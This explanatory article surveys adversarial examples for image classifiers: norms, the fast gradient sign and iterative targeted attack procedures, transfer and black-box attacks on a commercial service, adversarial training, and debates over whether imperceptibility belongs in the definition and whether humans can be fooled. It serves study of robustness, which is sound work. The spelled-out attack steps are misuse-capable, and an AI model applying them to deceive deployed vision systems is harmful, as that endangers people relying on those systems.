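# Whether adversarial examples must be imperceptible to humans, and whether humans are fooled by them

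## What is an adversarial example, and how is one made?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns photographs. An attacker takes a picture that an image classifier labels correctly and changes its pixels by small, calculated amounts so that the classifier labels it as something else. Definitions differ on whether the altered picture must also look unchanged to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that such alterations can affect human viewers, at least when people see the pictures only for a moment.

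The usual illustration is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda". Goodfellow and his colleagues added a faint pattern to it, and GoogLeNet then labelled the result "gibbon" with high confidence.

### Pictures and classifiers as arithmetic

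A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for classifiers, is therefore a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Many programs first divide every number by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1. This leaves the picture the same but also divides the measured size of any change by 255, so that measurement means little unless the scale is given.

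A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a probability for each of its categories. The category with the highest probability is its answer. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, typically have a thousand categories. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called parameters. The attacker changes the picture but not the parameters. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues point out in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that any change to the picture, such as a little more red in one pixel, slightly shifts the output probabilities. An attack combines many of these shifts.

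### The size of a change

The perturbation is the change an attacker adds to the original, or clean, image. Two measures of its size are common in the literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is ordinary distance extended to 150,528 dimensions, one for each pixel value. The perturbation size, usually written as the Greek letter epsilon, is the limit an attacker sets on the chosen norm.

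The two norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. If every value in the picture moves by 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, the L-infinity norm is 32, or about 0.125 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the L2 norm is 32 × √150,528, or roughly 12,400. If instead one value jumps from 0 to 255 and the rest stay the same, both norms are 255. That is the largest possible L-infinity norm, but the L2 norm is about fifty times smaller than for the first change.

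Most work on images uses the L-infinity norm, which limits the change to each pixel value. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that this stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels to erase or draw part of an object. His example comes from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In the L2 norm, one 4 and one 9 are only 2.83 apart, while a 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is 4.8 from the original, even though it is still recognizably a 4. In the L-infinity norm, the noise is the smaller change, as it should be, at 0.3 compared with at least 0.76 between different digits.

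How visible a perturbation is depends heavily on epsilon. The panda's epsilon was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Elsayed and colleagues call that change imperceptible because an ordinary image file could not store it. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used an epsilon of 16 or less on the 0 to 255 scale in most of their experiments, because they judged that viewers would take such changes for slight noise, if they noticed them at all. The perturbations that Elsayed and colleagues showed to people were 32 or larger, and people could notice them on the screen.

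### Why tiny changes add up

A simple classifier shows why changes this small can matter. Suppose its score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values, on the 0 to 1 scale, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001. An attacker may change each value by up to 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The most damaging choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, because every change then raises the score. The total increase is 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, that is enough to raise the probability of "gibbon" from 32% to 68%.

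Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If each value goes up or down by 0.01 on a coin toss, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.004 when all weights are equal in size. The adversarial change moves the score much further because of its direction. In the general formula given by Goodfellow and colleagues, the score can move by epsilon times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs, so the possible movement grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity norm of the change stays the same.

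Goodfellow and colleagues tried this attack on a simple weighted-sum classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% with an epsilon of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. They observed that people can still read the changed digits easily, and that the damaging pattern does not look related to 3s or 7s. Modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers and are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave enough like weighted sums to be vulnerable to the same attack. Their evidence was indirect, because it came from the success of attacks that assume this similarity.

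### The gradient method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient of a loss instead. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives a chosen category a low probability. It is usually minus the logarithm of that probability, which is about 4.6 when the probability is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The gradient lists, for each of the 150,528 values, how fast the loss would change as that value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure also used in training, computes the whole list in a single pass.

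Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size epsilon in the direction of the gradient's sign, and named this the fast gradient sign method. Kurakin and colleagues broke the step into many small ones. Their method pushes a picture towards a chosen wrong category as follows.

1. Start from the clean image, and fix the target category, the limit epsilon and a small step size.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target category at the current image.
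3. Lower every pixel value whose gradient is positive by one step, and raise every value whose gradient is negative by one step. Only the sign counts.
4. Clip the result: return any value that has moved more than epsilon from its original to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Go back to the gradient computation with the new image, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

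In symbols, with X for the image, α for the step size and J for the loss, each round computes

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip( Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, target)) ).

Kurakin and colleagues used a step of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and ran 20 rounds for an epsilon of 16. A pixel value that starts at 120 can finish between 104 and 136, and one that starts at 250 cannot exceed 255.

Repetition helps because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current image, so the best direction changes as the image does. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, the single-step method halved a network's accuracy even at the smallest step sizes. Larger steps added little until epsilon passed 32, and by 128 they ruined the pictures for human viewers as well. The repeated method made finer changes that left the content intact, and it misled the network more often. Neither method guarantees a wrong answer on any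 given picture.

The procedure above is a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong answer. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so the attacker changes the image in the direction that raises the loss for the correct category. Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on ImageNet, which has many breeds of dog, could produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, so they also targeted the category the network had rated least likely. Goodfellow illustrates why a target can matter with face recognition at a secure building, where an intruder gains nothing from being mistaken for just anyone. Targets are also useful in research on people. If a perturbation aimed at "dog" makes viewers answer "dog" more often, that is a more specific effect than a general rise in mistakes, which a degraded picture could also cause.

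### Transfer from one system to another

The gradient method requires access to the classifier's parameters, and nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. A perturbation computed for a network can therefore influence people only if it transfers, meaning that it also affects a system it wasn't computed for. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer between networks. They suggested that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so perturbing an input in the same direction misleads them all.

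*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested this on five ImageNet networks, using 100 pictures that all five labelled correctly. Untargeted perturbations made from a single network transferred well, and the other networks correctly labelled only 5 to 39% of the altered pictures. When a perturbation was meant to produce a specific wrong label, a second network gave that label at most 4% of the time.

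Liu and colleagues improved on this by attacking several networks together. They averaged the probabilities that four networks gave to the target label, searched for a perturbation that raised this average, and tested the result on the fifth network. The fifth network gave the target label for 11 to 46% of the pictures, depending on which network they had held out. The perturbations were also larger, with a root-mean-square change (the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values) of about 30 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 23 before. Size alone does not seem to explain the improvement, since larger perturbations from a single network had not helped.

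A plausible reason is that a perturbation computed on one network can exploit that network's peculiarities, while one that must work on four has to rely on what they have in common, and a fifth network probably shares some of it. Liu and colleagues' geometric measurements only partly support this explanation. The gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles to one another, which is evidence against the idea that large networks simply share their weights. But on the one picture the researchers mapped, the regions where each network gave the target label had almost the same centre, and the held-out network had a smaller region in the same place.

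They also tested their perturbations on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose networks and training data they did not know. It returned a label judged by eye to be close to the target for 18% of the pictures made by attacking four networks at once, and for 2% of those made by attacking a single network. Elsayed and colleagues used the same approach for their human experiment, attacking ten networks at once.

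### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. At each stage, the trainer perturbs the training pictures to fool the current network, then adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the perturbed pictures their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a digit classifier's error rate on single-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

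Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for a picture, y for its label, L for the loss, and δ for any perturbation within the limit. The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is the training. For the attack, they used the repeated gradient method from a random starting point, called projected gradient descent, which *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) still describes as the most widely used choice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, their network labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with an L-infinity limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Ordinary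 training reached 95.2% on clean pictures, so the added resistance came with lower accuracy on them. A network trained this way is called an adversarially trained, or robust, model.

The recipe keeps the label y for every perturbed picture, which is correct only if the perturbation is class-preserving, meaning that it leaves the object's true category unchanged, whether or not anyone can see it. A large enough perturbation can change the category. Mądry and colleagues remarked that some of their larger digit perturbations, with an L2 norm of 4.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, might confuse a human too.

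### Detecting an effect on people

A network outputs probabilities, so researchers can measure even a tiny shift towards the target. Small shifts are harder to detect in people, who nearly always answer "cat" when shown a clear photograph of a cat. To test people, researchers therefore use methods from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception.

In a two-way forced choice, the participant must pick one of two answers, such as "cat" or "dog", and can't reply "neither" or "not sure". If the experimenter balances the two answers, guesses will match the intended one 50% of the time in the long run, which is the chance level. For example, if the picture shows an aeroplane and the perturbation pushes towards "dog" on half the trials and "cat" on the rest, neither answer is right, so a perturbation with no influence should match the participant's choice 50% of the time.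 How far above 50% counts as evidence depends on the number of trials. Pure guessing typically strays from 50% by about 5 percentage points over 100 independent trials, and by about half a point over 10,000. A rate of 55% is therefore weak evidence of influence in the smaller experiment but strong evidence in the larger one.

When the true category is one of the two answers, 50% is the wrong comparison, because people do much better than chance on clean pictures. The researcher has to compare error rates with those for clean pictures, or for pictures with a scrambled or flipped perturbation of the same size. Forced choice also cannot reveal that a participant took the picture for some third object, as Veerabadran and colleagues note.

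The other device is a brief display, of tens of milliseconds, followed at once by a mask, a high-contrast random pattern that keeps the visual system from continuing to process the picture after it disappears. Elsayed and colleagues gave two reasons for the time limit. People who see a picture so briefly make some mistakes even on clean images, so a small influence can show up in the error rate. A short display also leaves less time for signals to travel back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. Researchers believe this makes the brain work more like the networks in these attacks, which only pass information forward.

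## Where do the rival definitions come from?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for photographs and handwritten digits altered with an "imperceptible non-random perturbation" so that a network mislabelled them. Earlier that year, Battista Biggio and other security researchers had published a very similar attack that set no condition on what people could see. Goodfellow, a co-author of the Szegedy paper, regards the two discoveries as concurrent because an email from 2012 already mentions Szegedy's results. He has also argued for dropping imperceptibility from the definition.

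### Two discoveries in one year

According to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of the field, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what networks had learned, not to break into a system. They therefore looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. They expected to see changes to the background or the object's shape, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

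Their search solved this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f is the network, x the clean image, r the perturbation and l a chosen wrong label. The solution is the closest image to x that the network labels l. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it. In the examples they showed, AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The root-mean-square change averaged about 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 1.7 on the 0 to 255 scale.

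The formula has no condition about what viewers can see. The researchers noticed the invisibility in its solutions, and described it variously as "imperceptible", "hardly perceptible" and "visually hard to distinguish". They printed clean and altered pictures side by side, but reported no experiment with viewers. The handwritten digits needed much larger changes, averaging between 0.058 and 0.14 depending on the classifier. Summarising the work a year later, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the eye could not tell the pictures apart "on some datasets", such as ImageNet.

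Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, considered an attacker who wants a malicious file to get past a detector. Their version of the problem was:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

The function g is the detector's score for "malicious", x₀ is the original file, and d measures how far the altered file x is from x₀. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes an error. Biggio and colleagues instead limited the size of the change and looked for the most confident error within that limit. They reasoned that a defender could catch a file that only just passes by adjusting the detector's threshold slightly.

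The budget represented the attacker's effort or cost and didn't depend on what an observer might notice. A spammer, for instance, can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. In the main experiment, the detector looked for malicious PDF files by counting keywords in their structure. Deleting an embedded object tends to corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. With 5 to 10 added keywords, malicious files almost always got past a linear classifier whose workings the attacker knew.

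Their demonstration on digits confirms that they did not require the changes to be invisible. They altered an image of a 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7, and allowed the pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, to change by a total of 5,000. That is enough to switch about 20 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. In one version they also moved the image closer to genuine 7s, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

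Biggio and Roli trace such attacks back to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Anyone reading the email could see the changed words. Biggio and Roli call these messages the first adversarial examples against such filters, although nobody used the term then.

They also say the main misconception about these attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. The smallest change that works measures a classifier's sensitivity, which interested Szegedy and colleagues. But an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change, and a defender needs to know how far accuracy can fall under any change up to a given size. Later image research often sets a limit on the size of the change instead of minimizing it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time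 Canaries* (2026), for example, describes a common attack as one that maximizes the loss within a limit on the norm.

### The case for a small or invisible change

Many researchers still refer to the human observer in their definitions. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) defines adversarial examples as inputs perturbed to make a model err, "despite the perturbations being imperceptible or negligible to humans". *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes the perturbations as "intended to be imperceptible or harmless to a human observer". Other definitions require only closeness. The condition in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* is "remaining close to the original input under a specified perturbation measure", with no reference to people. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes a definition based on small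 perturbations as often the most intuitive and widely accepted.

The best reason for requiring the change to be imperceptible is that this singles out the surprising errors. Every imperfect classifier gets some pictures wrong, but Szegedy and colleagues found that a tiny change to a correctly classified picture could produce a wrong answer. Researchers had assumed that a good network would be stable under such changes, because they do not normally turn one kind of object into another. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concedes that the effect might sound trivial if the altered picture did not resemble the original, but it is interesting because the two can look identical.

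A comparison on handwritten digits in the 2013 paper supports this. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on the 0 to 1 scale, which left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, although they left the digits much easier for a person to read. The adversarial errors therefore did not happen because the digits had become hard to read in the ordinary sense.

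The requirement also separates adversarial examples from pictures that are just hard to recognize. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, object to grouping them with hard images, ambiguous images and visual illusions, because people get those wrong too. A person and a network may both misidentify a blurred photograph taken at dusk, so it reveals little about how they differ. If two pictures look the same to a person but a network labels them differently, that is better evidence of a difference.

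Finally, a limit on the size of the change makes claims testable. Anyone can compute a norm, so two research groups can attack the same network under the same limit and compare results. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that research on large language models has lost this advantage because its problems are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. They add that even the older problem of resisting norm-limited changes remains largely unsolved.

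However, testability is a reason to require a small change, not an invisible one, because researchers can calculate a change's norm but need an experiment with viewers to check that nobody can see it. *Teach Me to Trick* mentions humans in its verbal definition, but its formula requires only that the distance from the original stay within a set limit and that the model's label be wrong.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which concerns medical scans, treats imperceptibility as a further requirement in many applications and gives it a formula, h(x) = h(x_adv). The formula's stated purpose is to preserve the image's "perceptual or semantic content", but an image can change perceptibly while its semantic content stays the same. For example, a thin scratch across a photograph of a cat is easy to see, but it preserves the class because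 the photograph still shows a cat.

Invisibility is harder to require in text, because a reader can see any changed word. Researchers who attack language systems often try to preserve the meaning instead, for example by replacing words with synonyms. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) collects eleven definitions from earlier papers, most of them about language, and only four of the definitions refer to what people can perceive or how they would classify the input.

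### The 2017 definition and Goodfellow's three points

Goodfellow once used a narrow definition himself. In an earlier article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, he wrote that people make adversarial examples by "modifying real examples slightly". He used a separate term, "rubbish class examples", for images that belong to no category but that a network confidently assigns to one.

The broad definition comes from *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, a February 2017 OpenAI blog post by Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot, Sandy Huang, Yan Duan, Pieter Abbeel and Jack Clark. The definition covers any input that an attacker "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The post's illustrations include the panda, but also a stop sign that an attacker alters with stickers or paint, which drivers could see.

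Goodfellow defended this wording in a keynote lecture at a security workshop in 2018. He acknowledged that the field had no standard definition and that usage had changed. But he said he had coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, and so felt "somewhat within my rights to push a definition". He drew three points from the 2017 wording.

Goodfellow has said that an adversarial example need not involve a small or imperceptible change to a clean image. His example is a photograph he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model gave it a single tag, "material". When he blurred the picture, the model recognised it as still life photography, so he concluded that the model could handle this general kind of image and that the bag was causing the failure. His family could tell that the object was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. Goodfellow counts the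 photograph as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model.

He also said that mistakes should be judged against correct behaviour, not human perception. Human labels may be the best available approximation to what a picture actually shows, but people make errors and fall for illusions. Ideally, he said, a machine would be harder to fool than a person.

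His remaining point was that a failed attempt to fool a classifier can still count as an adversarial example. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 altered pictures to each of two classifiers, and one mislabels 900 of them and the other 300. If all the attempts count, the error rates on adversarial examples are 90% and 30%, and the second classifier is clearly more resistant. If only successful attempts counted, any classifier that made at least one such mistake would have an error rate of 100%, because the pictures it labeled correctly would be left out.

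The arithmetic is right, but researchers who reserve the term "adversarial example" for successful attempts can still report 900 and 300 out of 1,000, as long as they have another word for the attempts. Many do reserve it this way. For example, the formulas in *Teach Me to Trick* and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* both require the model's answer to be wrong. Whether to count failed attempts is also separate from the dispute about perception, since an attempt with an invisible change can fail too.

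### Small changes as a research game

Goodfellow gave a practical reason why so much research restricts attackers to small changes. To score a classifier on an altered picture, researchers need to know the right answer, and having people label every picture an attack produces is slow and expensive. If the change is small, researchers can reuse the original picture's label.

On this view, the limit exists to keep the label valid. Goodfellow wanted this limit, epsilon, to be as large as possible while still preserving the class, because a larger limit tests the classifier on more of the inputs it could receive. He called it a common misconception that researchers want perturbations to be small so that they are imperceptible. A researcher who cares about invisibility would stop enlarging the perturbation when viewers begin to notice it, while one who follows Goodfellow would continue until the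 image's class was about to change.

He described this kind of research as a toy game and as the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. He valued it for its clarity and difficulty, but did not think it modelled real attacks. The results disappointed him, because he had hoped that some simple method would win the game and also work on inputs outside it. Instead, the best defences came from training directly on the game's own measure of success, and they did not work outside the game. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes limited in the L-infinity norm was highly robust to those changes, but attackers could still break it by limiting the sum of the absolute changes instead. If the term "adversarial examples" covered only changes within the L-infinity limit, this would not count as a weakness to them.

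### What the broad definition costs

Suppose a shopper takes the same photograph of the apple without meaning to fool anything, and the model again answers "material". Under the broad definition, only Goodfellow's photograph is an adversarial example, because the definition depends on how the picture came about. Nobody could tell the two apart by examining the images. Goodfellow's photograph also resembles the hard images that Wichmann and Geirhos want to keep separate, since his own family hesitated.

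Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) accept this consequence in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which adopts the 2017 definition. They write that what matters about an adversarial example is "that an adversary supplied it, not that the example ...". This definition is sensible for security. A classifier that fails on one picture in a million will rarely fail by accident, but an attacker who finds that picture can submit it every time.

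The broad definition is less useful for comparing human and machine vision. Under it, saying that a classifier has adversarial examples means little more than saying that it makes mistakes, because an attacker could deliberately choose any input the classifier gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues extend the idea to people, who can be fooled by camouflage and disguises. If those cases count, adversarial examples fooled people long before neural networks existed, and we don't need a laboratory experiment to show that people are susceptible.

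Researchers who use the broad definition can recover most of the precision it gives up by stating their threat model. Mądry and colleagues, for example, reported their network's accuracy on small colour photographs together with the attack used, the norm that measured the changes and the limit on their size. This makes the claim precise and testable under either definition. The broad definition requires researchers to specify a threat model each time because, unlike the narrow one, it doesn't include one. Gilmer and colleagues describe several threat models, only some of which require the attacker to go unnoticed.

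Shen, Chen and Wang (2020), in *Incorporating Hidden Layer representation into Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, take a position in between. They count imperceptible changes, visible patches and unrecognisable patterns as adversarial, but exclude any change that turns the object into something else. For example, a classifier makes a mistake if it misreads an F with a few stray pixels, but they see no point in calling the image adversarial if the added pixels turn the F into an E. The 2017 definition has much the same effect because it requires a mistake, and "E" is then the right answer.

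Elsayed and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Papernot, adopted the 2017 definition for their experiment on people. They further objected that requiring imperceptibility would make adversarial examples for humans impossible by definition.

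## Would a perception-based definition make people immune?

Elsayed and colleagues gave two arguments that a definition based on human perception would make people immune to adversarial examples, regardless of any experimental result. The first concerns definitions that judge a classifier's mistakes against human answers, and the second concerns definitions that require an imperceptible change. Each argument holds if the definition is read strictly, but people can still be fooled under looser readings, which are often closer to what researchers mean.

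### The argument from human answers

The argument about human answers can be set out as follows.

1. An adversarial example makes its target give an answer that differs from human output.
2. If the target is a person, the target's answer is human output.
3. Human output cannot differ from itself.
4. Therefore nothing can be an adversarial example for a person.

Elsayed and colleagues contrasted this with a task that has an objectively correct answer, such as deciding whether a number is prime. A model should give the correct answer to such a task rather than match people's guesses, which would probably be poor if they were in a hurry.

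The conclusion that people are immune follows only if "human output" means the same thing in every premise. Suppose a participant sees a perturbed photograph of a cat for 65 milliseconds and presses "dog". If the correct answer is whatever answer this participant gives at that moment, then "dog" is correct and no mistake is possible. If the correct answer is what the participant or other people would say with plenty of time to look, it is presumably "cat", and the participant has made a mistake.

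People regain some immunity if the standard is the judgment of other people who see the picture under the same time limit. A viewer then counts as fooled only when they disagree with the majority, so a perturbation that swayed nearly everyone would count as fooling almost nobody.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, give a definition precise enough to check this reasoning. They compare a classifier f with a "base classifier" g, which in vision tasks is the human visual system. A perturbation δ within a norm limit is adversarial for f if

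f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x), and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

In words, f and g agree on the clean image x, the perturbation δ doesn't change g's answer, and it does change f's. Suggala and colleagues wanted to stop penalising classifiers for changing their answer when the true label had changed. But if f and g are the same viewer under the same conditions, the last condition becomes g(x + δ) ≠ g(x), which contradicts the one before it, so no perturbation of any size can be adversarial. The contradiction disappears if f is a hurried viewer and g an unhurried one. Both can call the clean picture a cat, and the unhurried viewer can still call the altered picture a cat while the hurried viewer calls it a dog.

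People can be fooled even when their own answers set the standard, provided those are their answers to the original picture. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) describes a common definition of this kind, which compares a classifier's prediction on the altered input with its prediction on the original. Under that definition, a person who answers "cat" to the original and "dog" to the altered version has been fooled.

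*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) describes attacks as making small changes so that an input is "classified incorrectly – in the eyes of a human", which comes close to the wording that Elsayed and colleagues reject. It also cites evidence that some attacks worsen people's decisions under time pressure. The two statements are compatible if the person judging the answer has more time than the person giving it.

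Elsayed and colleagues also relied on human answers in their experiment, counting a response as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the clean image. Their argument therefore rules out only a definition in which the viewers' answers being tested also determine which answers are correct.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Their argument about imperceptible changes has a similar form.

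1. The change in an adversarial example must be imperceptible to people.
2. Changing a person's classification of a picture changes what that person perceives.
3. A change in what a person perceives is not imperceptible to that person.
4. Therefore no adversarial example can change a person's classification.

Whether a perception-based definition would make people immune depends on the test for "imperceptible". The word could mean that a viewer still perceives the same category, does not notice the change when seeing the altered picture alone, or cannot tell the altered picture from the original in a discrimination test.

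If "imperceptible" means that the perceived category stays the same, people are immune, but only because the definition excludes any change of category. This is also an odd use of the word, since it would cover even an obvious scratch across a photograph of a cat. The definition also leaves open whose perception counts. In the 2018 experiment, Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations large enough for people to notice, but kept them class-preserving "as judged by a no-limit human". Such a change can still sway somebody who sees the picture for a fraction of a second.

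If "imperceptible" means unnoticed in a single view, the argument fails, because a perturbation can change what someone perceives without their noticing that anything was changed. If a typesetter accidentally turns "casual" into "causal", a reader of the printed page reads a different word but may not realize that it was altered. Similarly, a person who sees only the perturbed cat, and takes it for a dog, has no original to compare it with and doesn't notice the perturbation.

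Elsayed and colleagues supported their argument with two pictures in which the influence is visible. One is a photograph of a cat, altered so that a network labels it a computer, and the alteration added features that look computer-like to people. The other contains a printed patch that makes networks label the image a toaster, and the patch looks somewhat like one. These pictures show that a perturbation can contain visible features of its target, but not that every perturbation that influences a person must do so.

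How easily people notice a perturbation also depends on its size and on the image. In the human trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were poor at detecting small perturbations and much better at detecting ones with a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The paper suggests that changes of that size may be too noticeable for the attack to count as truly successful, although 8 is a standard limit in robustness research. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* notes that perturbations are most visible in very uniform regions, so the same pattern might be obvious in a clear sky and hard to find in foliage.

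The discrimination test is the strictest of the three. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) uses "imperceptible" in this sense, to mean that a human "cannot visually distinguish" the altered example from the original. The argument of Elsayed and colleagues is strong under this definition, as simple arithmetic shows.

### How much indistinguishable pictures can change an answer

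Suppose a viewer answers "cat" to the clean picture with probability p and to the altered picture with the lower probability q. Call the difference D, so that D = p − q. Now an experimenter tosses a coin, shows one of the two pictures, and asks which it was. The viewer can use a simple rule: say "clean" if it looks like a cat, and "altered" if it does not. This is right with probability p when the picture is clean and 1 − q when it is altered, so

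accuracy = ½p + ½(1 − q) = (1 + D)/2.

The viewer may do better by using other clues, such as a grainy texture, so this is the least accuracy that is available. The same figure holds for a two-interval test, in which the viewer sees both pictures in random order and says which came first. A viewer who goes by the category answers alone, and guesses when they are the same, is right with probability

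p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + D)/2,

as long as the two answers are independent.

The formula also limits how far a perturbation can shift a viewer's answers. If A is the viewer's best possible accuracy at telling the pictures apart, the shift can be at most 2A − 1. If the viewer can do no better than chance, A is 50% and the shift must be zero. Elsayed and colleagues are therefore right if that is what "indistinguishable" means.

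Researchers often use a weaker standard. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, give 75% correct as an example of the accuracy that defines a threshold in two-interval tests. If a change counts as imperceptible whenever viewers score below 75%, the formula allows their answers to shift by up to 50 percentage points. The share of "cat" answers could fall from nearly 75% to just over 25%, so most answers would be wrong. At 55% accuracy, the largest possible shift is 10 points.

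A perturbation that reliably reverses someone's answers must be easy for that person to detect. If "cat" answers fall from 95% to 5%, D is 0.9, and the viewer can tell the pictures apart at least 95% of the time. The formula relates a viewer's answers only to that viewer's own ability to tell the pictures apart, so a network can switch from "panda" to "gibbon" even when a person can tell the two pictures apart no better than chance.

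Some formal definitions include the assumption that a small perceived difference leaves the label unchanged. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) include an "oracle" that supplies the correct labels, which for images is often a group of human annotators. They require that the change be almost imperceptible to the oracle and that the oracle give both inputs the same label. They observe that most earlier definitions left out the second requirement, in effect assuming that inputs the oracle perceives as close get the same label with probability 1. That assumption can fail near the boundary between two categories, where a slight difference is enough to change the label. Wang and colleagues treat the oracle as free of noise, whereas people often answer differently when they see the same brief display twice.

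### What people can tell and what they report

The formula gives the accuracy a viewer could achieve by making full use of the category answer. People may not achieve it when an experimenter asks them to tell two stimuli apart, and research on priming has examined a similar problem. In a typical priming experiment, participants see a masked number that they can barely classify, then a second number that they can see clearly. They respond faster to the second number if both are larger than five or both are smaller. Many researchers concluded that the brain processes the masked number better than participants' guesses about it suggest.

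Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, tested this by putting both measures on the same scale. They treated every response faster than a participant's median as a guess that the two numbers matched, and calculated how often those guesses were right. In three experiments, response times were no better than the participants' direct guesses at revealing the hidden number. The earlier conclusion relied on comparing a statistically clear average effect with a poor rate of correct guesses, which are different quantities.

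They illustrate the difference with birth weights. Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than newborn girls on average, so guessing a baby's sex from its weight is right only about 55% of the time. Yet the averages of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls will clearly differ. Similarly, an experiment with thousands of trials can show convincingly that a perturbation shifts people's answers, even if a viewer could hardly tell the altered picture from the original on any one trial.

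*Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* reports evidence to the contrary. Some of its participants were at or near chance in identifying the hidden stimulus at most of the time intervals tested, while others did well, yet all of them showed the same pattern of priming, which grew as the interval lengthened. If people's responses can carry more information than people can use when asked directly, they may score below (1 + D)/2 on a discrimination test. If a viewer couldn't tell two pictures apart, that would then be good evidence that any effect is small, but not proof that there is none.

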